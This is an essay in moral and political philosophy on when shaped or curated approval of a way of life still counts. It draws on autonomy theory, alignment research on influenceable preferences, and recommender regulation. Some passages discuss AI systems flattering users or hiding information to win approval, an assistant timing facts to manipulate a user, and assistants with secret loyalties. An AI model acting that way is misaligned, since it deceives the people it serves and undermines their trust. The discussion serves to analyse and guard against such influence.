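If Ana chooses the town after watching the film, the choice seems to be her own, even though the diary would have led her to choose the commune. Whether her approval counts for less because of that depends on what goes wrong when a curator shapes approval, and philosophers give several incompatible accounts of this.

An endorsement is manufactured if the selection or presentation of alternatives would have produced it whether or not the life was good for the person. Manufacture comes in degrees. In the earlier example of 200 people, the curator won approval from 90% of those in bad lives and 95% of those in good ones, so manufacture was nearly complete. The film is probably a milder case, because an accurate film would have given Ana some sign if the town had been bad for her. Her approval is therefore still some evidence that the town is good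 for her.

### Manufacture and its neighbours

An endorsement is clearly manufactured when a curator tries many presentations on Ana and keeps whichever leaves her content with the life she has. Because she lives in the town, it ends up showing her 20 interviews with people who regret joining the commune. If she had lived in the commune, it would have ended up showing her the town's loneliest residents, and she would have approved of the commune.

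An adaptive preference can form without a curator. Suppose the commune stops taking newcomers, and Ana, who had hoped to join, soon decides that she never wanted to, like Elster's fox with the grapes it couldn't reach. The curator's interviews, by contrast, change only Ana's picture of the commune, which would still take her.

Someone who persuades Ana gives her reasons she can examine. When her brother argues that she would miss her choir, she can ask whether the commune has one. If it does, his argument fails. One-sided persuasion can shade into manufacture, as with the 25 true claims for the town.

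Education changes what Ana can notice. A teacher takes her class to the commune and has them ask how many members have left, and why. Ana may decide she prefers the town, but she can now ask the same questions there, and the teacher doesn't control the answers. If town life were bad for her, the lesson would make her more likely to find out. A school that taught her to ask these questions only about communes would be closer to manufacturing her approval of the town.

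Manipulation can wrong a person without making her endorsement unreliable. Suppose an assistant learns that Ana worries about money after phone calls with her father, and it brings up the commune's debts only on those evenings. This is manipulation even if the debts really would ruin her and the assistant would have kept quiet about a solvent commune. Her approval of the town would then still be good evidence, because the assistant would not have steered her towards the town if it had been worse for her.

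### Approving of one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. On his account, a desire is fully a person's own if she wants it to move her to act and identifies with it wholeheartedly. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to practice law every day, but she doesn't approve of that desire and would rather paint.

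The criterion catches a feed that keeps Ana watching when she wishes she could stop. It is less useful for judging her approval of a whole way of life, because that approval is already a judgement about her own desires. Anyone who sincerely endorses her life passes almost automatically, and a curator that won Ana over completely would make her wholehearted too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports a general version of this objection, that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's reflective judgements as much as her ordinary desires, and that testing those judgements by further reflection starts an infinite regress.

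John Christman looked instead at how the desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) quotes Christman's conditions. The person must not have resisted the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational. Christman later asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how she acquired it.

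Ana could take a version of this test. Someone would give her a complete record of what the curator showed her and what it passed over, and ask whether she minds. An objection would be informative, but acceptance would be harder to interpret, because she might simply trust the curator, and trust makes it easier to win her approval for a bad life.

She might also reject calm reflection as the standard. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. Even the choice of ideal conditions for reflection therefore depends on what they call meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. They distinguish these from preferences about how one's preferences change. For example, Ana might be glad to love music more but not want subliminal messages to cause the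 change.

Researchers who study real conversations have to apply a standard like this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for cases in which an AI system changes users' sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect their "authentic values", for instance because they adopt its confident verdicts without thinking critically. A transcript can show that a user accepted a verdict immediately, but usually not where her earlier values came from, which Christman would want to know.

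### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that the wrong of manipulation lies in the influence itself. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her own decision. Someone could manipulate her by lying or by playing on her fears. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it helps people think. Placing salads at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, though the benefits may justify it.

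This fits the assistant that mentions debts on Ana's worst evenings. It fits an ordinary feed less well, because a feed may exploit her weaknesses without anyone intending it to. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, considers three possible sources of the intention. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions of its own, each employee may honestly deny having planned the effect, and attributing intentions to the algorithm is highly controversial.

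Graff discusses a proposal by Pepp and colleagues that doesn't require an intention to manipulate. They suggest that something a system does is manipulative only if the system does it partly because it tends to influence people in that way. A feed that keeps certain clips because they make Ana content with staying at home would meet this condition. A friend who happens to invite her to a concert when she is feeling lonely would not, since he would have invited her anyway.

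Graff thinks the proposal goes in the right direction but worries that nobody can explain most outputs of a large neural network. Graff instead treats the wrong as a kind of negligence. Influence is wrongful, other things equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. On this view, autonomy requires that a person can respond to good reasons and that the reasons she acts on fit her wider commitments. If Ana wants above all to live near her family, a feed that gets her excited about the theatre every night and never reminds her of her family would risk leading her to act on reasons that don't fit that commitment.

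*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Similarly, hidden influence is a reason to suspect that Ana would have approved of a bad life too, but it doesn't establish this. She might also have approved of one if nobody intended to influence her. If 90% of people with bad lives are content because of a feed, their approval is equally uninformative whether or not an engineer planned this.

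### Unchecked power and objective standards

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with her. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes every day, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to someone who can interfere in one's choices without having to answer for it. On this view, a curator that could narrow Ana's menu at will dominates her even if it never does so, or does so only for her good.

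The objection to domination is about Ana's position. Her approval could still be accurate, just as the slave may be right that he eats well. But unchecked power can distort what people report. If Ana knows that the curator reads her answers and controls what she sees next, she has a reason to sound grateful.

Other philosophers judge the life a person endorses instead of the influences that led to the endorsement. Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that every society should secure for its members, including health, practical reason, friendship and play. She describes malnourished women in rural India who saw nothing wrong with their condition until a government programme taught them about it. Their earlier contentment did not show that they were doing well. The list concerns what people are able to do, so a nun can fast without lacking a capability, provided that she could eat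 if she chose to.

Serene Khader uses a similar standard but is slower to conclude that contented people lack autonomy. Khader is concerned with preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that they would probably change under better ones. Under the last criterion, the people themselves have a say, and Khader wants outsiders to deliberate with them about what to change.

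A society that kept its members hungry but cheerful would fail these standards. They would help little in judging Ana's case, because her town probably secures everything on Nussbaum's list. They set only a minimum, and the commune, the order and the theatre might all exceed it too. A curator could therefore meet the standards while keeping a whole population in mediocre lives, which is the future MacAskill worries about.

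### When shaped approval may be enough

Donald Bruckner thinks philosophers have been too hard on adaptive preferences. People constantly adjust what they want to what they can have, and Bruckner argues that many of the resulting preferences are rational and worth acting on. For example, a pianist who injures her hand may come to love teaching. Bruckner distinguishes the good cases by the person's own appraisal of the preference. Bruckner doesn't require full information for that appraisal, which would be too demanding.

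Bruckner separates adaptation from changes that rest on false beliefs about the thing a person has stopped wanting. The defence therefore doesn't apply if Ana loses interest in the commune because 20 interviews have wrongly convinced her that half its members are miserable. It might apply if the curator left her beliefs accurate and helped her enjoy the town, perhaps by reminding her of good evenings there. A person who comes to enjoy a life she can't leave may well be better off. But Ana could choose any other life, and the curator would be helping her settle for the town as though she had no choice.

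A more radical defence holds that endorsement is part of what makes a life good. Ronald Dworkin argued that nothing can improve a person's life unless she endorses it. If her endorsement were all that made her life good, any life she approved of would be good for her, even if a curator had won that approval. No endorsement would then count as manufactured.

Few defenders go so far. Dworkin excluded approval won by methods that weaken a person's ability to reflect on the merits of a change. L. W. Sumner, who identifies welfare with satisfaction with one's life, requires the satisfaction to be informed and autonomous. Bykvist describes other theories that combine endorsement with some objective worth. All of these theories must distinguish the endorsements that count from those that don't, so they still need the criteria they might have seemed to replace.

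### Five cases

Ruth grew up among families devoted to a religious order, went to its school and joined at twenty. She is now forty and glad she did.

A benevolent curator works out which life would be best for Ana and quietly arranges what she sees so that she chooses that life and likes it. It has no owner who profits from her choice.

An engagement system, by contrast, only maximises viewing time. Contented people who stay at home watch more, so the system has come to favour clips that keep them contented and at home, although no engineer planned this.

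Tomas lived in the town, toured with the theatre and then joined the commune. Thinking about other lives makes him restless, so he asks his assistant not to show him any for five years. When the five years end, he approves of the commune.

Finally, Ana reads a full account of how a curator chose her clips, and she still approves of the town.

The table shows whether each criterion objects to the approval or to how it came about.

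| Criterion | Ruth's upbringing | Benevolent curator | Engagement system | Tomas's request | Ana after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with higher-order desires | No | No | No | No | No |
| Acceptance of the history | If she can't reflect on it freely | If Ana would have resisted | If the viewer would have resisted | No | No, if she reflects freely |
| Intentional hidden influence | No | Yes, if it exploits weaknesses | No | No | Only to what happened before |
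| Unchecked power | If nobody checked her parents and school | Yes | Yes, to the company's power | If he can't cancel | Yes, if she can't change it |
| Objective standards | Only if the life falls short | Only if the life falls short | Only if the life falls short | Only if the life falls short | Only if the life falls short |
| Would a bad life have won approval too? | Probably | Yes, when the curator errs | Yes | Partly | Perhaps |

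The criteria differ most over the benevolent curator, which is acceptable under Frankfurt's criterion but objectionable under Pettit's, however well things turn out. Suppose the curator picks the right life for 90 people in 100 and makes all 100 approve. An observer who knows its record should be 90% confident that a given person's life is right for her, and learning that she approves should not change that. Now suppose the curator leaves people freer to disagree, and seven of the ten with the wrong life refuse to endorse it. Of the 93 who approve, 90 have the right life, so learning that someone approves should raise the observer's confidence to about 97%. A curator that makes everyone approve therefore destroys useful evidence, even if it is kind and skilful.

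How to judge the engagement system depends largely on whether there can be wrongdoing without a wrongdoer. Susser and colleagues' definition covers the system only if someone intended the effect, while Pepp and colleagues' condition and Graff's view probably cover it even if no one did. The dispute makes no difference to an observer trying to learn from people's approval.

Ruth's parents and teachers told her openly what they wanted her to believe, so they did not manipulate her. Her approval may still be weak evidence that the order suits her, if her upbringing would have left her content with it either way. It would be stronger evidence if many children from her school had left the order and she had seen how they got on. This limits what a stranger can learn about the order from the fact that Ruth likes it, but it is no criticism of her parents.

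Tomas passes almost every test. He knew three ways of life when he made his request, and he wanted help with his own restlessness. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a system should not avoid all changes to users' preferences, because users often consent to them. But Tomas's consent doesn't keep his information up to date. After five years he knows a great deal about the commune and very little about what the theatre is like now, so his approval is good evidence that the commune suits him but weaker evidence that it suits him better than the theatre would.

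Susser and colleagues think that once a person knows about an influence, it becomes an ordinary part of her deliberation, which would make Ana's approval after disclosure the best case. But disclosure doesn't show her what the curator left out. If she learns that it passed over 180 contented commune members, she can correct her estimate of how many regret joining, but she still hasn't heard what the contented ones like about the place. Disclosure helps an observer only if it makes people in bad lives withdraw their approval more often than people in good ones. If approval stays at 90% in the first group and 95% in the second, disclosure hasn't helped.

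### The objection that every preference has outside causes

If outside causes discredit approval, it may seem that no approval counts, because everyone's tastes have outside causes. Ruth's faith came from her parents, and Ana's love of sport came from her town.

An endorsement can have outside causes without being manufactured. Ana's belief that it is raining is caused by the rain, and this doesn't make it less reliable, since she wouldn't believe it on a dry day. If a hypnotist had made her believe it, she would believe it in any weather. Likewise, an outside cause of approval does no harm if it would have led her to disapprove of a bad life. A frank friend and a long stay on the farm are outside causes that make her approval more reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, which it couldn't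 do if it required people to have made themselves.

The answer works less well when the same cause changes both what a person approves of and what is good for her. Ruth's upbringing may have given her a capacity for prayer that makes the order a good life for her and would make the town a dreary one. Her approval of the order would then be correct even though her upbringing produced it. With a different upbringing, the town might have suited her better, and she would have been correct to approve of it. Asking whether she would have approved of a bad life then helps little, because her upbringing also determined which life would be bad for her.

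### Judging a life by preferences it produces

Bykvist addresses this difficulty by comparing how a person would feel, in each life she might lead, about that life and the alternatives. The numbers below follow one of Bykvist's cases, with the town and the commune added. A positive number means Ana favours a life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is indifferent.

| Where Ana lives | Her attitude to the town | Her attitude to the commune |
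|---|---|---|
| In the town | 0 | −2 |
| In the commune | 8 | 6 |

Ana prefers the town by two points wherever she lives, so the town seems to be better for her. It also seems plausible that a life is good for her if and only if she would favour it while living it. By that principle, the commune is good for her and the town is not. Together, the two principles imply the contradiction that a life that isn't good for her is better for her than one that is.

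Going by the preferences she actually ends up with would avoid this problem, but that rule can't always help with deciding. In another of Bykvist's cases, a philosopher chooses between a post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and would prefer whichever life they had chosen. The rule counts either choice as best once it is made. It would also let a curator justify any steering afterwards by pointing to the preferences that the steering had produced.

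Bykvist's own solution is to count only how each possible self rates the life she leads. Ana in the town rates her life at 0 and Ana in the commune rates hers at 6, so the commune is better for her. Her preference for the town doesn't count, even though she would have it in either place. This casts doubt on the earlier claim that a curator serves Ana badly by steering her into a theatre that she would rank last wherever she lived. Under Bykvist's rule, the theatre is the best life for her if she would love it more while living it than she would love any other life while living that one.

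The rule explains why Ruth's order may be good for her, since she has become someone who loves it. On its own, though, it would reward a curator for making people love whatever they have. If a system raised Ana's rating of the town from 0 to 7, the town would become the better life for her under the rule. Bykvist assumes that only rational, autonomous and authentic attitudes count, so the rule can't show whether a curator has tampered with them. It also requires comparing how strongly two possible selves feel, and their ratings may not share a scale.

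### Eight definitions of alignment

Engineers face the same difficulty when they specify an AI system's goal. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what it means for a system to act on a person's preferences when its actions can change those preferences. Their model scores everything the system does separately under each set of preferences the person might come to have, and they compared eight ways of combining the scores.

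| What the system aims for | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the preferences of that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The best record as judged by final preferences | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The best record as judged by initial preferences | Can lock in early preferences |
| The best record as judged by the preferences people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still cause unwanted influence |
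| Satisfaction at each moment, leaving preferences to develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Still allows quick tricks such as clickbait |
| The best record as judged by one set of "correct" preferences | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Results at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

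In one example, Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. The first showing scores −100 by his original preferences but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment gets a total of zero after the second showing and a positive total from the third, so it will convert him if it plans for three or more steps. Scoring every showing by Bob's final preferences is worse still, because he ends up glad it happened and his original objection never counts.

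Using Bob's initial preferences protects him unless he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, in which case the system will act to keep him one. Following initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there, whatever he later said.

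The final-preferences rule comes closest to judging a way of life by the approval of the people who end up living it. Carroll and colleagues compare it with a standard method of training language models, in which people judge a response after reading it. This method rewards a model for winning approval by any available means, including flattering people and hiding information from them.

Carroll and colleagues also show that nobody can tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. If Bob were instead a boy who hated piano lessons until he could play, the mathematics would be the same, but many people would want the lessons to continue. They conclude that designers must either accept systems that often do nothing or make contestable judgements about which influence is legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people already help one another acceptably without a theory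 of how to do it. A ninth definition might succeed where these eight failed, though the piano example suggests that it would need to consider more than the preferences themselves.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from changes the system might ignore. It argues that designers need to know what caused a change to tell whether it is legitimate. One sign of legitimacy it considers is that people deliberated over all the information presented to them. That test is sensible in an experiment where everyone sees the same facts, but it would not protect Ana, because she could deliberate conscientiously over everything her curator chose to show her.

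*Constructive Alignment* replies to Carroll and colleagues more directly. It objects that their most cautious definition always permits inaction and would probably often recommend it. It proposes letting systems influence people within five limits. A system should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper values, and she should endorse the result at the end. The system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, or make the factual beliefs behind them less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

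Requiring endorsement at the end has the same weakness as the final-preferences rule, because a curator could satisfy it by manufacturing the endorsement. The other limits have to prevent that. The limit on factual beliefs would rule out the 20 regretful interviews, but it would not stop a curator that kept Ana's factual beliefs accurate while slowly making her fonder of the town.

The limit on shifting preferences might help, but it depends on a comparison with how Ana's preferences would otherwise have developed. The limit applies to the gap between the two paths, added up over time. A shift of 5 points that lasts 120 months therefore uses as much of the allowance as a shift of 60 points that lasts 10 months, and lasting benefits, such as a love of reading, count against the system as lasting harm does. To avoid this, the paper allows different baselines, such as what a human tutor would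 have done for a student. A tutor is a reasonable baseline for arithmetic, but for Ana's choice of a way of life, the baseline might be her mother's advice, a random feed or no advice at all. A curator could be well within its limit under one of these baselines and far outside it under another.

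## Who should select, and how the selection can be checked

Ana's present curator could be replaced by her mother, a random feed or no advice at all, but other arrangements are possible. The company behind her feed could keep selecting what she sees, or the government could do it instead. She could hire an assistant that works only for her, or hear directly from the commune, the order and the theatre. Each arrangement would show her a different set of lives, and someone has to choose an arrangement before anyone knows which life suits her.

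### Companies, and a duty to show more

When a company follows demand, no official has to decide how people should live, which is a great advantage. If Ana tires of football, the company loses her attention until it finds her something else. *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2018) cites research in which repetitive recommendations bored users, so variety can be profitable. It also cites a Dutch survey in which most people valued being broadly informed, although they expected this less from social media than from news organisations.

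But the company learns what Ana wants from a record that its own selections helped create. If she gets bored, it can show her a new sport, but it has much less reason to show her a life in which she would stop being a customer.

Helberger and colleagues ask whether recommenders should instead serve exposure diversity, meaning variety in what people actually take in rather than in what exists. They describe three versions, with news in mind, and each would give Ana a different selection. A system designed for her autonomy would show her the options it had set aside and let her change the selection. One designed for public deliberation would show her the commune's admirers and critics answering each other. An adversarial system would deliberately favour lives that most people ignore or look down on, rather than aim for balance. Helberger and colleagues think the market may supply the first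 version and some of the second, but they look to public service and non-profit media for the third.

European rules on television programme guides set a precedent by letting governments require a prominent place for public service channels. A British parliamentary committee was more cautious in 2013 and concluded that policies to increase diversity should act only on supply. A film about the theatre would satisfy such a policy even if it sat in an archive and Ana never came across it. Going further means influencing what she watches, though the influence can be open and mild. One research project gave readers a widget that showed how politically balanced their reading was and let them decide whether to change it.

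Checking a menu for diversity also requires deciding what should vary. Suppose one menu offers Ana four leisure towns in four countries, and another offers the town, the commune, the order and the theatre, all within ten miles. The first is more varied by country and the second by how people spend their days. *Diversity of What?* (Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues) calls the concept ambiguous and reports interviews with staff at three Dutch public service media organisations about how they understood it. *Recommenders with a Mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2021) proposes ways to measure whether a news recommender serves particular democratic aims. Someone has to choose the aim before an auditor can use such measures to check whether a system meets it.

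*Diversity by Design* (Helberger, 2011) includes random exposure among the possible policies. Random exposure doesn't fully avoid the problem, because it still needs a list to draw from. If 900 of the 1,000 lives on the list involve salaried jobs in cities, most of the lives Ana sees will too.

### When states choose

A government could draw up the list. It has to answer for its choices if voters can dismiss it. It can also pay to show lives that no advertiser would support, and schools already do some of this. But governments want people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and have children, so they have a stake in how people live. Unlike a company, a government can also fine or imprison a rival curator.

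Russia restricts by law which ways of life people may promote. In November 2024, President Vladimir Putin signed a law against "childfree propaganda". Kyiv Post reports fines of up to 400,000 rubles (about $4,100) for individuals and 5 million for organisations. Kyiv Independent's *Russia fines woman in occupied Crimea for 'promoting child-free lifestyle'* reports that the first recorded fine, of 50,000 rubles, was given to a 29-year-old woman in occupied Sevastopol in January 2025. The evidence against her included a meme in which the director Quentin Tarantino says that he makes movies, not babies.

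The ban also silenced mothers while it was still a bill. The Russian regional magazine 7x7 (2024) reported that an online group with nearly 150,000 subscribers, where women described the strain of motherhood and some admitted regretting it, had deleted all its content. Its administrator was not prepared to check nine years of posts for anything that might bring a fine. A young woman deciding whether to have children therefore hears less from people who are happy without them and from people who are unhappy with them, and both losses push her towards having children.

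The government is also adding to the ways of life that people encounter. Euronews' *Традиционные ценности* (2026) reported in October that public-service advertising would have to show prosperous families with many children. In August, film-makers received guidelines on portraying families. The guidelines are voluntary, but critics quoted in BFM.ru's *Для российских кинопроизводителей разработали рекомендации по освещению темы семьи* (2026) said that earlier voluntary guidelines had become compulsory in practice. The advertisements will deliberately show large families as rich and happy, as Brazil's novelas apparently did unintentionally with small families.

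At the end of 2026, Russia's parliament was considering a broader bill that would punish material that "discredits" traditional values. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian lawmakers move to start fining ordinary citizens for ‘discrediting traditional values’* (2026) reports that in November a committee recommended passing the bill at its first reading in the State Duma, the lower house. Individuals could be fined up to 5,000 rubles for a first offence, and organisations that repeatedly refused orders to delete material could be fined 5 million. The Culture Ministry and the media regulator Roskomnadzor would decide what counts, guided by a 2022 decree whose list of values includes a strong family, creative labour, collectivism and "the priority of the spiritual over the material". A cheerful film about Ana's leisure town might be judged to discredit the last three. Services that delete material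 within 24 hours would escape liability, so a cautious service would delete it before judging whether it broke the law.

Russia's related ban on "LGBT propaganda" suggests how such laws expand. Russia introduced the ban in 2013, supposedly to protect minors, and extended it to all ages in 2022. In 2023 its Supreme Court declared an "international LGBT social movement" extremist, according to Mediazona's *Russian court fines news site over $13,000 over swingers article* (2026). In April 2026 a Moscow court fined the gaming platform Roblox 8 million rubles under the ban, after Roskomnadzor objected to a "positive assessment of non-traditional values", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia fines Roblox 8 million rubles over ‘LGBT propaganda’* (2026).

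China's campaigns have targeted a mood more than a particular way of life. In September 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a two-month campaign against content that stirs up negative emotions. Its targets included incitement, rumour and posts claiming that hard work or study is useless. In 2021, however, Chinese platforms removed discussion groups devoted to "lying flat", the choice to work little and want little, which is as much a way of life as Ana's.

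The campaign has a possible defence. If despair holds people's attention, a feed may show them far more of it than their neighbours feel, and a regulator that corrected this would leave them better informed. But deleting gloomy posts is a poor correction, because it removes accurate complaints along with exaggerated ones. If people who dislike their way of life have to keep quiet, others will hear only from those who approve of it.

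The European Union has mostly regulated curators and left it to others to choose which ways of life people see. Article 27 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Both articles have applied in full since February 2024, and the largest platforms had to comply some months earlier.

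Courts as well as regulators have enforced these rules. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for the campaign group Bits of Freedom against Meta, whose apps offered a feed without profiling but kept switching people back to the profiled one. The court ordered Meta to make the unprofiled feed easy to find and to respect the user's choice. That December the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. The fine concerned verification badges, the archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. It didn't concern the selection of posts, but outsiders need access to data to audit a curator's selections.

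The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers only techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Ana's 20 regretful interviews might well count as deceptive, but her lawyer would also have to prove that they had caused her significant harm or were likely to, which would be hard because she lives comfortably in a leisure town. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act wouldn't help her much either, because she could use it to learn that her feed favours clips similar to those she has watched, but not to find out that the theatre exists.

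### An engine or an agent of one's own

Perhaps the selection should start from Ana herself. In *Brave new world?*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2025) argues for "choice engines", systems that ask people about themselves and then recommend what they should choose. He wants the law to authorise or even require them in some areas, while leaving people largely free to choose otherwise. An engine might list some options, add a warning to a poor one, or forbid it, and Sunstein considers each step more paternalistic than the one before.

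The best argument for such engines is that people differ. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help, so a label can change the average diet and still do little good. A campaign promoting communes might similarly attract sociable people who were already happy in Ana's town and miss the lonely ones. An engine that could distinguish between the two groups could tell only the lonely people about communes.

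Sunstein's examples are mostly pensions, cars and refrigerators. A buyer who rejects a car that costs $800 more but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years has probably made a mistake, and an engine can flag it. No similar calculation shows that Ana is making a mistake by not joining the religious order. Sunstein also warns of engines that serve the provider. A pension engine might put people into plans with high fees, but they could discover the fees later. Ana would have a harder time discovering that her engine had described the commune less favorably than it deserved.

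Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, restates the case using Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who both defended free choice partly because people know their own circumstances better than officials do. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that for Mill, choosing also trains the chooser. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years can still opt out of the next one, but may have lost the judgement needed to do it well. The essay adds that an engine which steers people towards what they would want without their biases must first determine which of their wants are biases, for example whether Ana's dislike of getting up at five is a failure of self-control or a good reason not to become a nun.

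The objection about wants is very hard to answer, but the evidence for the loss of judgement is thinner. Cosmos Institute cites an experiment in which school students using ChatGPT for mathematics scored 48% higher on practice problems and 17% lower on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the drop in exam scores. An engine could likewise ask Ana what she would miss on the farm and leave the judgement to her.

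An assistant that answered only to Ana would remove the provider's interest. She would pay for it as she might pay a lawyer. It could consult several feeds, look up what they had left out and act as the independent source that limits a biased persuader's influence. It could also widen her menu in the ways that defenders of AI advice hope. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a later essay in MacAskill's series, favours giving citizens wide access to very capable AI advisers, though its aim is to protect democracy.

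Ana would have to trust that the assistant was serving her. The same essay lists secret loyalties among the dangers of advanced AI, where a system appears to serve one party while undetectably serving another. It discusses them in the context of coups, but an assistant that secretly favored leisure towns would be a smaller case of the same problem. Even a loyal assistant would act on Ana's current preferences. If ten years of feeds have led her to find communes ridiculous, it may filter them out. People with more money would also probably have better assistants.

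### Members as curators

The commune, the order and the theatre could each decide how to present themselves to Ana, under rules that gave every way of life the same space. This would spread the power to select widely and draw on members' knowledge of things that an outside curator would miss.

However, these groups want recruits, and a religious order that needs novices to maintain its buildings has as much reason to present itself favorably as a town that needs taxpayers. A rule could give some of each group's space to former members, chosen at random from a list the group didn't control. For the commune, this would bring in the people who left to found a second one as well as those who left in misery.

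Many ways of life also have no organisation to speak for them. Religious orders and theatres have representatives, but people who live alone, have no children or work three days a week do not. Russia's mothers lost their place to speak when its administrator became afraid. If organised groups wrote the whole menu, it would overrepresent lives that people lead in groups. It would also leave out lives that nobody has tried yet, which Mill most wanted people to invent.

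A public broadcaster can find ways of life that aren't profitable to show, the people who live them can describe them, and an AI assistant can pick out those that suit Ana. But none of these candidates is good enough to select without someone checking for mistakes.

### Menus that nobody else can see

People used to see, without trying, the options other people were shown. Everyone who bought a given newspaper saw the same advertisements, so a financial adviser could report a fraudulent tax scheme that would never have fooled her, and a teacher could report an advertisement that preyed on teenagers. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues point out in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* that complaints about exploitative advertising have come mostly from concerned outsiders like these. When advertising is targeted, the adviser and the teacher may never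 see the advertisements they would have reported.

Milano and colleagues call this loss of shared context epistemic fragmentation. They define a person's context as who she is and what the platform shows her, and fragmentation means that people can't see one another's contexts. This differs from a filter bubble, because Ana could have a varied feed and still not know that her neighbour's feed has shown the theatre every week for a year. She can't object to a difference she doesn't know about, and her neighbour can't object for her without knowing what Ana's feed leaves out.

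Telling Ana more about her own feed doesn't solve this, because an explanation of the clips she saw won't show her the ones she missed. She may also like what is wrong with her feed. Milano and colleagues imagine a sexist car advertisement shown only to people who agree with it, who are unlikely to complain. Similarly, if a feed mocks communes only to people who already find them funny, its operators will probably hear no objections.

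Leaving the job to a regulator has problems too. Britain's advertising regulator has used fake profiles of children to find out which advertisements a child would see. This works when the regulator already knows whom to worry about, but it would have to guess that women in leisure towns were missing out on the theatre before it could check. A regulator that defines harmful content also fixes a definition that should change as people argue about it. It also matters who writes the definition, and the Russian bill is an extreme example.

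Milano and colleagues therefore want citizens to be able to see parts of one another's contexts. They suggest four ways to start:

- adding noise, so that some people outside the target group also see an item;
- limiting the share of what each person sees that may be targeted;
- banning targeted advertising;
- building new public spaces in which people can compare what they see.

The Markup, a newsroom, tried something like the last of these with its Citizen Browser project, which set out to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that recorded what platforms showed them. Facebook moved to shut it down on privacy grounds. Milano and colleagues treat this as a sign that the interests of platforms, regulators and citizens are badly aligned, but the privacy worry is real, and it is worse for assistants than for advertisements. Ana might not mind strangers learning that she had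 seen an advertisement for a van, but she would mind very much if they read her conversations about leaving her husband.

Summary figures would expose less about individuals. A company could publish how often each way of life appeared to people of each age, sex and region, with small groups merged so that nobody could be identified. A reader might then learn that, in leisure towns, the theatre reached 9% of men and 2% of women. Such figures would have revealed the gap between men and women in who saw Facebook's advertisements for mechanics, without anyone placing test advertisements. The figures would not show how each life was portrayed, so 20 interviews with people who regretted a life would count the same as 20 interviews chosen at random.

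### Assigning people to rival curators

A more direct check would test how the menus affect approval. Researchers would recruit people from Ana's town and randomly assign each to one of two curators for a year. One group would see the menu from the town's usual feed, and the other would see a menu drawn up jointly by the commune, the order, the theatre and some of their former members. At the end, someone independent of both curators would ask each person in private whether they were glad to live as they did.

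If approval is 90% in one group and 85% in the other, the menus have changed the answers of at least one person in 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about 680 people in each group. The number comes from a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05²

Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% would take about 3,800 people in each group. Comparing six curators with one another involves 15 comparisons, so researchers would need stronger evidence for each. Detecting a five-point fall would then take about 1,240 people per group, or 7,400 in all. Platforms routinely run much larger tests, but academic experiments such as *Nudging towards exposure diversity*, which divided 337 people among four news recommenders, are much smaller. With groups of that size, researchers could reliably detect only a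 fall from 90% to about 74% or lower.

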